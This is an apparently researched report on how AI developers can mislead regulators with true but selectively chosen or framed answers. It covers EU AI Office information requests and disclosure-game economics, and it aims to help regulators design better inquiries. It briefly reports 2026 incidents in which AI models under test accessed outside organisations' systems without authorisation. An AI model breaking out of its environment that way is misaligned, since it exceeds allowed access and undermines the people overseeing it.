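# How AI developers frame true answers to regulators' technical questions, and how to design inquiries that resist it

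## What do regulators ask AI developers, and what can an answer leave out?

A regulator that wants to know whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is dangerous usually has to ask the developer, the company that built it, because the developer runs most of the tests, keeps the records and employs the people who understand them. The standard tool is a request for information, a formal written demand that a company answer questions or hand over documents. Lying in reply is risky, but a developer can also answer with true statements chosen, worded or arranged to leave a better impression than the full facts would, a practice called selective framing in this report. How much a reader can learn from an answer that contains no false statement is an old question in economics and in the regulation of older industries, and it became a practical one for the European Union in 2026.

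In the summer of that year, AI models being tested at several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got into the computer systems of outside organisations. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, received additional questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the letters went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen,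 the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and by October had sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It also asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*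 (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 December a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations may follow in December or January.

The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were full and plain or carefully framed. Nothing on the public record shows that either company framed its reply selectively. The only judgement made public is that the voluntary documents were insufficient. Officials would have sent a letter only about gaps they noticed, so this judgement does not show whether the documents had others.

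### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In its guidance, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues do not suffice.

The mildest formal power is the request for information. *Article 91*, as the European Commission publishes it, lets the Commission ask for the documentation that the Act requires a developer to draw up, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and specify the information wanted. This last requirement limits the request, because a regulator can specify only what it knows or guesses to exist. The developer must answer. It may do so through lawyers, but it remains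 responsible, and can be fined, if the information is "incomplete, incorrect or misleading".

The Commission can also test a model itself. Under *Article 92*, in the same European Commission text, it may do this to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance where the answers to its requests have been insufficient. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026), which sets the procedure, its access can include source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission's experts could then attack a safeguard themselves. But a model's weights don't record past tests, so the Commission would still need documents and people to learn how often the developer had attacked the safeguard, and with what result.

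Its power to question people is less clear. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* reports that officials may question company staff, but neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviews. The most likely basis is the power to inspect a company's premises. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office gained this power through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, a draft from the member states' negotiators would have given inspectors access to "premises, documents, employees and data". The same draft would have freed developers from any duty to answer a "simple request" but exposed them to fines for distorted data. The current Article 91 contains no such exemption.

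People who work with a developer can also bypass its management by reporting suspected violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, which the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A panel of 60 independent experts can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work, but that request goes to the developer, whose authorised representatives answer it like any other. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

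In the United States, an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission can order a company to file written answers to specific questions. Members of Congress write letters, which bring publicity but no penalty unless a committee follows up with a subpoena. Governments and international bodies also circulate voluntary questionnaires. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), state laws in California and Illinois address the development stage indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly third-party audits, but their main disclosure duties still apply to a model's deployment. Whether a company is answering a subpoena or a voluntary questionnaire, it drafts the reply from its own files.

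### What goes into a technical answer

The Office asks whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Someone has to assemble the answer because nobody at the company can simply look it up, even though it sounds like a yes-or-no question.

An evaluation run is one test of an AI model under stated settings, giving one result. Staff choose a version of the model, decide which safeguards to switch on, and write or borrow a set of tasks. They set how many attempts the model or the simulated attacker gets and how much time and computing power each attempt may use. They also decide how to score the outcome, such as whether a safeguard fails if an attacker gets past it once in a hundred tries or only if the attacker obtains something useful. Each of these choices is a test setting, and changing one can turn a pass into a failure even if the model and safeguard stay the same. A result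 reported without its settings is therefore hard to interpret.

Developers' answers draw on planned tests, incident logs and staff judgement. An incident log records unplanned failures, and its contents depend on what the company's monitoring was set up to catch. Engineers decide whether an odd result was a bug in the test or a fault in the model, whether an old failure still matters after a fix, and whether a safeguard that holds most of the time "works". Lawyers then review the draft. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to prepare for the Commission's requests with clear internal ownership, legal review and accuracy checks. This is sensible advice, but while accuracy checks reduce false statements, they do not ensure that the accurate statements are the important ones.

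The regulator sees the finished answer and seldom knows how much material lay behind it. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems; it confirmed a fourth after widening the search, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界, in *欧盟委员会称已收到OpenAI和Anthropic答复，正评估两家公司就AI模型侵入其他机构系统事件提供的信息* (2026). The item is a machine-written digest, so its details deserve some caution. If the digest is right, Anthropic's July statement that it had found three incidents was true but undercounted them, with no sign that the company meant to mislead. The count depended on which records the company had searched, and only the company could search them.

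Several things keep an outsider from knowing the size of such a pool. Runs are easy to repeat, and Article 91 does not require a developer to announce a run before starting it, so an abandoned or disappointing run may leave no trace outside the company. Much of the testing happens before release, a stage that some lawyers say the Act does not cover. The regulator is also small. The two AI Office units that deal with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models employ 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If all 71 only read replies from 30 companies, there would be two or three people per company, too few to go through 141,000 records by hand even if a developer sent them.

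### One question, four answers

An invented case helps to separate the ways an answer can mislead. A developer has built a safeguard meant to stop its model from helping with dangerous requests. In 50 evaluation runs, the safeguard held 30 times and failed 20 times. A regulator, which does not know that there were 50 runs, writes: "Does the safeguard work? Please supply the results of ten evaluation runs." The developer could send back any of the following answers.

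| Kind of answer | What the developer writes | What the regulator can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | "Yes. The safeguard held in every run we have carried out." | Nothing, unless it obtains a log of a failed run |
| Concealment | "Yes. We enclose the results of six runs, and the safeguard held in each. We are unable to supply the other four." | Four results are missing |
| Selection | "Yes. We enclose the results of ten runs, as requested. The safeguard held in all ten." | Nothing is missing |
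| Emphasis | "Yes. The safeguard held in a clear majority of runs, twice as often as the one it replaced. Annex F contains the results of all 50." | Everything, if someone reads Annex F |

All four answers open with "yes" and differ in what follows. The "yes" itself is not a lie in any of them. The regulator did not define "work", so a developer whose safeguard holds three times in five can say yes in reasonably good faith.

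The false answer is the only one that a single document can refute, which is one reason a well-advised company avoids it. Any one of the 20 failed logs would be enough, and so would an engineer willing to talk.

Concealment means leaving out an item that the reader can see is missing. If the regulator in the example asks for ten results and receives six, it can demand the other four or draw its own conclusion about why the developer withheld them. If it assumes that all four were failures, it arrives at six out of ten, which is the true rate. The developer would be foolish to send this answer, because it has 24 more good results it could use to fill the gap. Concealment is much more tempting when the request names a specific item, such as the most recent run or the test of a particular version, because the developer can't substitute another.

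Where the request leaves the choice open, selection is the better strategy for a developer that wants to look good. The developer supplies as many facts as the regulator asked for, but chooses favourable ones from a larger pool. Every result in the third answer is genuine, and each is close to what economists call a verifiable fact, one that a company can withhold but not fake, because the reader can check it. If the regulator sends an expert to check all ten logs line by line, the expert will find them in order and may well become more confident in the safeguard. But by choosing which runs to submit, the developer can show the safeguard holding in all ten every time. If it had drawn ten runs at random, the safeguard would have held in about six of them, and it would have held in all ten only roughly once in 340 draws.

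A developer can leave out results without intending to mislead. The 20 failures may have come from an early version that engineers have since repaired, and the staff who compiled the answer may have left them out as irrelevant. In that case, the ten clean runs would be a better measure of the current safeguard than the full 50. But the failures may instead have come from the settings closest to a determined attack, and the wording of the third answer would be the same. Some selection is unavoidable, since no regulator wants every record a company holds, and whoever leaves things out has to use some principle.

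Emphasis covers the order and wording of true facts, the comparisons a developer draws, and the volume of material it provides. The fourth answer omits nothing and even contains more than the regulator asked for. But "a clear majority" is a generous description of 30 out of 50, and the comparison with the old safeguard shows improvement without showing whether the new results are good enough. The 20 failures are in Annex F, which might run to several hundred pages. The Commission's rules partly address this problem at a later stage of its proceedings, by giving a company that disputes the preliminary findings at most 50 pages for its observations. Supporting annexes do not count towards the limit as long as they are purely evidential and proportionate in number and length. A patient reader can correct for emphasis using the answer alone, by counting the failures in the annex.

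The regulator cannot tell how the third answer misleads, however patiently it reads the reply. It would need to know that there were 50 runs, but the reply omits that number and the regulator did not ask for it in its letter.

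## Why would a developer reveal bad news it could omit?

The developer with 50 runs could hide its failures because it had so many results to choose from. Suppose instead that it has a single result, which it can show or keep to itself. Around 1980, economists found conditions under which withholding even a bad result doesn't help the developer, so almost every developer shows what it has.

### The unravelling argument

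Suppose a safety test scores a model from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The score is verifiable, so the developer can only show it or withhold it. Whatever the score, the developer wants the regulator to think as highly of the model as possible. Economists call this a disclosure game.

Suppose the regulator at first assumes that a silent developer has an average score of 50. Any developer that scored above 50 will then disclose its result, because silence would make its model look worse than it is. That leaves only scores of 50 or less among the silent developers, and their average is 25. Once the regulator lowers its estimate to 25, developers with scores between 25 and 50 disclose too. The estimate drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after seven rounds only developers with scores below 1 are still silent. In the end the regulator takes silence to mean a score of 0, and only a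 developer that scored 0 has no reason to disclose. If both sides can follow this reasoning, they reach this result, called unravelling, without going through the rounds.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used a salesman and a buyer as his example, and named a regulated firm and its regulator as another case. His proof doesn't use the rounds. A salesman can always show everything he knows, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full facts would. The buyer therefore never underrates a product. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so he could overrate some products only if he underrated others. He therefore rates every product correctly. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman, who published separately in the same year, with essentially the same argument.

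The buyer in this model is sceptical and assumes that whatever the salesman left out is as unfavourable as the report allows. The buyer reads vague statements the same way. If a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. A regulator who read this way would take "our safeguard blocks at least 90% of attacks" to mean that it blocks only 90%.

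The argument needs several things to be true:

- The facts are verifiable.
- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- The reader knows that the developer has the fact.
- Both sides know which direction is bad.
- The reader responds to what it sees, and is sceptical about what it doesn't see.

If developers could fake their scores, all of them would report 100 and the number would mean nothing. Penalties for false statements and the power to inspect test logs help prevent this. But Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can also verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", which is much harder to check than a score. He suggested another model, in which the buyer doesn't know how many pieces of data the salesman has, and left it for others to explore.

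### When disclosure has a price

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), both surveyed in Stocken's *Strategic Accounting Disclosure* (2012), dropped the assumption that disclosure has no drawbacks for the discloser. An AI developer that discloses might use up staff time, reveal a trade secret, face a lawsuit, or give an attacker useful details of a failed safeguard.

Suppose showing a result hurts the developer as much as losing 10 points in the regulator's estimate of its score. Developers below some cutoff will now stay silent, and the regulator will assume that a silent developer has the average score of that group, which is half the cutoff. A developer exactly at the cutoff would raise the regulator's estimate by half the cutoff if it showed its result. It is indifferent when that gain equals the 10-point loss, so the cutoff is 20. A developer that scored 19 would stay silent, because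 showing its result would raise the estimate by only 9 points, from 10 to 19. The worst fifth of results therefore stay hidden, and the regulator cannot tell a 19 from a 0.

A regulator can reduce what a developer loses by answering if it keeps replies confidential, or it can offset that loss with a fine for not answering. In this example, a fine worth 10 points would restore full disclosure. Formal requests under the AI Act carry the threat of a fine, but the Commission has to establish that a result exists before it can fine a developer for withholding it.

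### When there may be no result to show

The condition that matters most for technical questions is that everyone knows the firm is fully informed. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied firms that may or may not have the information investors want. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) note in *Evidence Games* that these were the first papers to drop the condition, and that they showed unravelling then stops before firms with the worst news disclose it.

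We can calculate exactly where it stops. Suppose the safety score runs from 0 to 1, with every score still equally likely. The developer has a result with probability *p*. With probability 1−*p* it has none, perhaps because nobody ran the test, and cannot prove that it has none. Assume for now that untested models are no better or worse than tested ones, so their average score would be ½.

Developers with results below a cutoff *t* stay silent, and so do developers with no result. A share 1−*p* of all developers has no result and an average of ½. A further share *p*·*t* has a result and hides it, and the average of those is *t*/2. A regulator who understands this will read silence as the average of the whole silent group:

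[(1−*p*)·½ + *p*·*t*·(*t*/2)] / [(1−*p*) + *p*·*t*]

A developer whose score is exactly *t* is indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this average must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives *p*·*t*² + 2(1−*p*)·*t* − (1−*p*) = 0, and the positive solution simplifies to

*t* = √(1−*p*) / (1+√(1−*p*))

The same algebra gives the share of silent developers that are hiding something, which comes to 1−√(1−*p*).

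| Chance that the developer has a result | Results it would hide | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Worst 41% | 29% |
| 75% | Worst third | 50% |
| 96% | Worst sixth | 80% |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | Worst 1% | 99% |

Because of the square root, the hidden share falls more slowly than the chance that the developer has no result. Between the second and third rows, that chance falls from 25% to 4%, but the hidden share only halves. To get the hidden share down to 1%, the regulator would need to be 99.99% sure that a result exists. It might be that sure about a standard test that every developer runs before release, but it could hardly be that sure about an unusual test, or about an incident that the company's monitoring may have missed.

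The formula also shows how much a developer can gain by replying "we did not run that test". In the second row, the regulator treats silence as a score of 33 out of 100, so a developer that scored 5 gains 28 points by passing for one that never ran the test. A developer that really has no result loses, because its model would score 50 on average but the regulator marks it down to 33, knowing that half of the silent developers are hiding a result. That developer therefore has a reason to prove that it never ran the test.

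A regulator can help a developer show that it hasn't run a test by asking whether the test took place, separately from asking for the result. A developer with a bad result then can't pass as untested without writing "no", a lie that a single log could expose. If the penalty deters lying, the regulator can believe a written "no" and treat the model as untested. Developers that won't write it evidently have a result, and unravelling works on them as before. The regulator can't draw the same conclusions from phrases such as "no results are available at this time", because a company could defend them whether or not it ran the test.

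A truthful "no" is also useful to the regulator because it identifies a risk that nobody has measured and that the Commission could test for itself. Asking does, however, give developers a reason to avoid tests that might go badly.

### When good and bad news are hard to tell apart

A high score on a test of hacking skill may impress an investor but alarm a safety regulator. In *Silence is Safest*, a summary of their research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bond and Zeng show that firms may stay silent when they are unsure what their audience wants. This requires that firms also dislike risk. Otherwise, they could rank results by how well the audience would receive them on average, and the unravelling argument would apply to that ranking.

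Suppose a model scores 90 for hacking skill, which an investor values at 90 points and a regulator at 10. If the company doesn't know whose opinion will matter, publishing the score is a gamble between 90 and 10. If the scores of silent companies average 60, staying silent is a gamble between 60 and 40, which has the same average and much less risk. So a cautious company with a score of 90 stays silent, and so does one with a score of 10. A company with a score of 50 publishes it, because both audiences will give it 50.

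Silence here indicates an extreme result, good or bad, so the usual sceptical reading would be wrong. Bond and Zeng cite two studies that fit the pattern. In one, the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In the other, the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, although the study's title attributes this to "countersignaling", in which the best keep quiet to set themselves apart from the merely good. The problem is probably greater for published reports than for replies to the AI Office, where the developer knows who is asking. A regulator can reduce the problem further by explaining how it will interpret a number.

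*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases in which revealing everything never leaves the informed party better off, because the other side uses the information to take whatever it can. For example, a shopper who proves how much she would pay for something can expect to be charged exactly that. In such cases, anything from full disclosure to none is possible. A developer might be in the shopper's position if a regulator asked how long a delay it could tolerate before releasing a model.

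### Do people read silence correctly?

Even if every other condition holds, someone still has to read sceptically. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do. In their laboratory game, a sender with private information decided whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. The experimenters also asked participants what they believed.

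Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about information they were not shown unless they got repeated feedback.

A developer can also hide bad results if some officials are naive about silence. In the first example, disclosure is free and the regulator knows that the developer has a result. Suppose there is now a chance *n* that the official who reads the reply treats silence as average, at ½, while any other official reads it as the average of the hidden scores, *t*/2. A developer with a score at the cutoff *t* is indifferent between disclosure and silence when *t* = *n*/2 + (1−*n*)·*t*/2, which gives *t* = *n*/(1+*n*). This is the earlier cutoff with *n* in place of the square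 root. If one official in five is naive, the developer can hide the worst sixth of results, the same share as when there is a 4% chance that it has no result.

The finding about feedback is discouraging for regulators, who have little chance to develop the right degree of suspicion. Laboratory participants can play many rounds and find out after each one what the other player withheld. A regulator may never learn what a developer left out, or may learn it years later from a lawsuit.

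Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, studied how people respond to incomplete information about AI systems. They recruited 330 people online and asked each to make 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or an image showed skin cancer. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy score, which was misleadingly high for a third of the bad systems. A group of 30 also saw a data-quality score that exposed the bad systems that the accuracy score missed.

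With no information, people delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. The accuracy score helped them choose better systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones. But it did not change how often they delegated, and it helped less when most systems were bad. When nine systems were bad, only one in four systems with a high accuracy score was good, so a careful participant would have done the task alone. People seem to have relied on the accuracy score without allowing enough for the number they couldn't see.

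The experimenters chose which scores to show, so a missing score was not a sign that a seller had something to hide. The study is therefore evidence about how people respond to incomplete answers, but not about how they respond when a seller chooses to withhold a score. Participants who saw both scores avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten, and earned about a fifth less than if they had delegated every decision to them.

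### Can a regulator do better by making promises?

Since silence is hard to interpret, a regulator might try to encourage candour by promising to go easier on developers that volunteer bad results. Hart, Kremer and Perry's main result is that, under fairly natural conditions, such promises gain the regulator nothing.

In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. If the dean makes no promises, professors with good evidence show it and earn 90. Those with bad evidence pretend to have none, so the dean pays everyone who shows no evidence 50, the average value of that group.

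To persuade professors with bad evidence to come forward, the dean would have to promise them more than she pays those who show nothing. She would then be paying more to professors worth 30 than to professors without evidence, who are worth 60. She would do better to move either salary closer to what that group is worth, and this remains true until the two salaries are equal and no longer separate the groups. The best policy she can announce is therefore to pay 90 for good evidence and 50 otherwise, which is what she would have paid without announcing a policy.

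The proof assumes that the informed party always wants the highest reward, whatever its evidence, and that the reader wants the reward to fit the facts. It also assumes that people tell the whole truth when they gain nothing by hiding part of it. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence. By the same reasoning, a regulator that reads each reply sceptically when it arrives does as well as one that publishes a schedule of rewards in advance.

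A regulator's promises can help when developers with different results fear different outcomes. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives an abstract counterexample that translates easily to regulation. Suppose that for a developer with a bad result, approval is worth 10, approval with restrictions 7, and a ban 0. A regulator that saw the bad result would want to ban the model, so without a promise the developer hides it. But the regulator could promise to impose only restrictions on anyone who shows a bad result, and to ban 30% of silent developers at random and approve the rest. Silence is then also worth 7 on average, so the developer has no reason to hide the result. For some mixtures of good and bad developers, the regulator does better than it would without the promise. No real regulator would adopt the scheme in this form, because it also bans 30% of good developers, which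 have no bad result to show. The underlying idea, that a developer afraid of a ban will accept a guaranteed lesser penalty, is more practical.

Some evidence also suggests that people are more honest than the theory assumes. In an experiment also called *Evidence Games*, Osun and Ozbay found that advance promises did change the outcome. Some participants disliked hiding evidence so much that they showed bad results even when this reduced their pay. Readers who could commit to a reward scheme took advantage of this and judged the other side more accurately, while the people being judged earned more overall. A company's reply goes through lawyers and managers before it reaches a regulator, so one engineer's discomfort about leaving something out may not affect the final text. That discomfort could matter more if the regulator questioned the engineer directly.

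## How much does an answer reveal when the developer picks the facts?

A developer with one result can only show it or withhold it, but a developer with 50 results and a request for ten can also send the ten that look best. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) modelled this kind of choice in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* and tested the model on students. In AI terms, a developer holds N results and may show a regulator up to K of them, but can't fake any. Both sides know N and K. The regulator forms an opinion of the system from the results it sees, and the developer wants that opinion to be as high as possible.

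### Showing the best K of N

The study's example uses coloured urns filled with lettered balls, but it works just as well with AI systems. In that version, a system is equally likely to be good or bad, and each evaluation run produces a grade.

| Grade | Chance for a good system | Chance for a bad system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 45% |

The developer knows whether its system is good or bad but can't prove it, because even a bad system gets an A in one run out of ten.

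A good system is 4.5 times as likely as a bad one to earn an A, 1.25 times as likely to earn a B, 0.8 times as likely to earn a C and 0.22 times as likely to earn a D. Replacing any grade in the answer with a higher one therefore improves the regulator's opinion of the system, so the developer sends its K highest grades whether its system is good or bad. It gains nothing by leaving a space blank, because the regulator treats a blank as a D.

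In principle, the regulator could instead treat every submitted result as a sign of a bad system, and then no developer would submit anything. Farina and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that better results always raise the reader's opinion. Their participants mostly behaved this way, and in 90% of comparisons the average guess was higher after the better answer.

Suppose the regulator receives a single, genuine A. If the developer ran only one test, the regulator's confidence that the system is good should be 0.45/(0.45+0.10), or 0.82. If the A is the best of ten, the calculation should instead use the chance of getting at least one A in ten runs, which is 1−0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%, for a good system and 1−0.90¹⁰, or 65%, for a bad one. Confidence should then be 0.997/(0.997+0.651), or about 0.60. In 50 runs, even a bad system earns at least one A 99.5% of the time, so the best of 50 leaves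 the regulator's confidence at about 0.50, where it started.

The same method works for longer answers. The next table shows how often a developer with each kind of system could fill the whole answer with As, and how confident the regulator should be if that happens. The last column gives informativeness, the correlation between the true state and the reader's conclusion across every possible answer, not just the best one. Farina and colleagues calculated it for every row except "1 of 4", where the value follows from the same grade chances.

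| Results shown | Good system can show all As | Bad system can show all As | Confidence after all As | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 45% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 1 of 4 | 91% | 34% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 1 of 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 of 50 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 of 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 3 of 10 | 90% | 7% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 3 of 50 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 0.53 | 0.24 |

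A regulator would learn more from a single run, if it knew there were no others, than from the best three of 50.

### Why a little choice can help the reader

An answer can become more informative as the developer gets more runs to choose from. A regulator learns more from the best of four runs than from a single run, and more from the best three of ten than from three runs reported without selection.

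This happens because choice helps good systems too. With one run, a good system fails to earn an A more than half the time, and the regulator can easily mistake it for a bad one. With four runs, it has an A to show 91% of the time. A bad system's chance of having one also rises, but only from 10% to 34%, so the gap between them widens from 35 percentage points to 57. By ten runs, the good system is almost certain to have an A while the bad one's chance is still rising, and the gap is back to 35 points. By 50 runs, the gap is almost zero.

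Farina and colleagues describe two opposing effects of a larger pool. High grades become less informative because bad systems can imitate good ones more often, while lower grades become more informative. A B from a single run slightly raises confidence that the system is good, to 0.56. If the B is the best of four runs, confidence should drop to 0.17, and if it is the best of ten, to less than 0.01, because a good system would almost certainly have done better. But the regulator sees lower grades less often as the pool grows. If K stays fixed and N keeps growing, every developer eventually sends only As, and informativeness falls to zero.

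In the model, asking for more results always helps, but how much depends on how many good results a bad system would have. On average, a bad system earns one A in ten runs and five in 50, so it would rarely have three As after ten runs but usually would after 50. If the regulator asked for ten results out of 50, a bad system would have enough As only about 2% of the time, and ten As would justify a confidence of 0.98.

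Ten results out of 50 are much less useful for the safeguard that held in 30 runs and failed in 20. A safeguard that worked only 30% of the time would still have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least ten times in 50 runs. The developer's ten clean runs therefore barely help distinguish a safeguard that holds in 60% of runs from one that holds in 30%. A regulator that knew there had been 50 runs could be certain only that the safeguard had held in at least a fifth of them.

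### What 414 students did

Farina and colleagues ran the urn game with 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University in 2023. Each student played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a new random partner each time. The sender saw the colour of the urn and N balls from it, and showed the receiver up to K of the balls. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be the good one. Senders earned more when receivers guessed higher, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. After every round both players saw the urn's colour and all N balls. The six treatments had K at 1 or 3 and N at K, 10 or 50. The researchers analysed the last 15 rounds, when players had had time to learn.

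When senders had no choice of balls, they filled only 66% of the spaces when K was 1 and 63% when K was 3. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled 95% to 100%, mostly with their best balls. On a scale where an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, the average grade in a one-ball answer rose from 2.31 with no choice to 3.63 with ten balls. Across all treatments, 24% of senders followed the best-K strategy exactly in all 15 rounds, and 56% followed it in at least 80% of rounds.

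A minority of senders seemed unwilling to deceive. They showed their best balls when the urn was good, but when it was bad they held back high grades and often showed their worst. In the treatments where K was 3, they made up 9% of senders when the pool was ten balls and 17% when it was 50. With 50 balls, they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best. Because what they showed depended on whether the urn was good or bad, they made answers more informative than the model predicts, especially with large pools.

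| Results shown | Informativeness predicted | What an ideal reader could have learned | What receivers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The predictions differ slightly from the earlier ones because the researchers based them on the balls that players actually drew. The advantage of a moderate pool appeared in what senders showed, which rose in informativeness from 0.73 with three balls to 0.82 with ten, but receivers gained little from it.

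Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew. After a single A, their average guess was 0.82 when N was 1, which was exactly right, and 0.64 when N was 50. In the model, the correct guess in the second case was 0.50, assuming every sender shows its best ball. Given how senders actually behaved, guesses when N was 50 were still ten percentage points too high on average.

Treating chosen evidence as if it were a random sample is called selection neglect. Farina and colleagues can explain their results by assuming that some receivers neglect selection entirely while the rest allow for it correctly. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) reports a similar split in an experiment by Enke, where most participants either ignored selection completely or corrected for it fully. The same paper suggests that people are most likely to neglect selection when nothing in the data reminds them of it,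 and ten clean logs with a covering letter contain no such reminder. Farina's receivers knew N, so their errors probably understate those of an official who doesn't know about the other 40 runs.

Receivers also overrated senders who left every space blank, by 10 points when K was 1 and 15 when K was 3. These errors were about as large as their errors with selected balls. Selection caused more error overall because it occurred in almost every round when the pool was large.

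A rule that senders must show exactly K balls would change very little when N is large, because senders already fill nearly every space. Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for the treatment with a single ball, where it should matter most. Informativeness stayed at 0.32, or rose to 0.34 if receivers became better at reading answers. The effect is small partly because the rule also stops reluctant deceivers from hiding a lucky A drawn from a bad urn.

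### When selected scores tell more than random ones

In the grade example, nobody can beat an A, so good and bad systems look alike once both have one. Many tests leave more room for top scores to differ. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, worked out when a decision-maker learns more from the highest scores in a larger pool than from the same number of scores picked at random. The answer depends on how the random error in the scores is distributed.

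Suppose each score is the system's true quality plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten scores will be too high by 1.54 on average, but a reader who knows it was the best of ten can subtract this. The corrected score has a standard deviation of only 0.59, so it is a more precise guide to the system's quality than one random score. The average of all ten would be better still, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

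With exponential errors, which produce large flukes more often, the best of ten scores instead varies about a quarter more than a single score does. Di Tillio and colleagues show in the 2018 draft of their article that selection always harms the reader in this case. With Gumbel errors, which lie between the two, choosing from a larger pool adds a fixed amount to the best score and leaves its spread unchanged, so a reader who knows N neither gains nor loses from the selection.

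These results are less reassuring for safety tests that end in a pass or a fail. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), by the same three economists, studies a researcher who runs several experiments with two possible outcomes and chooses which to report. This selection leaves an evaluator worse off if wrongly approving something would be harmful enough. A developer that reports "the safeguard held" leaves out whether it passed comfortably or narrowly, and with that much of the information that could have stayed useful even when the developer chose which result to report.

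Readers can sometimes benefit from selected evidence even if they don't fully correct for the selection. Degan, Li and Xie (2023), in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, found that decision-makers did not allow enough for a persuader's manipulation of the evidence, but could sometimes benefit from it anyway. The 2018 draft has a similar result for normally distributed errors. An evaluator who is strongly inclined to reject and unaware of the selection can make better decisions with the higher of two scores than with a random one. Selection leads such an evaluator to approve more often, and more of the extra approvals go to good candidates.

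Di Tillio and colleagues also show why a reader might tolerate selection. A researcher who expects no benefit from running one test and reporting whatever it finds may not run it, but may be willing to run two if allowed to show only the better result, which gives the reader some evidence instead of none. This argument could apply to a voluntary questionnaire, but it is weak for developers of the most advanced models in the EU, which have legal duties whether or not they expect to like the results.

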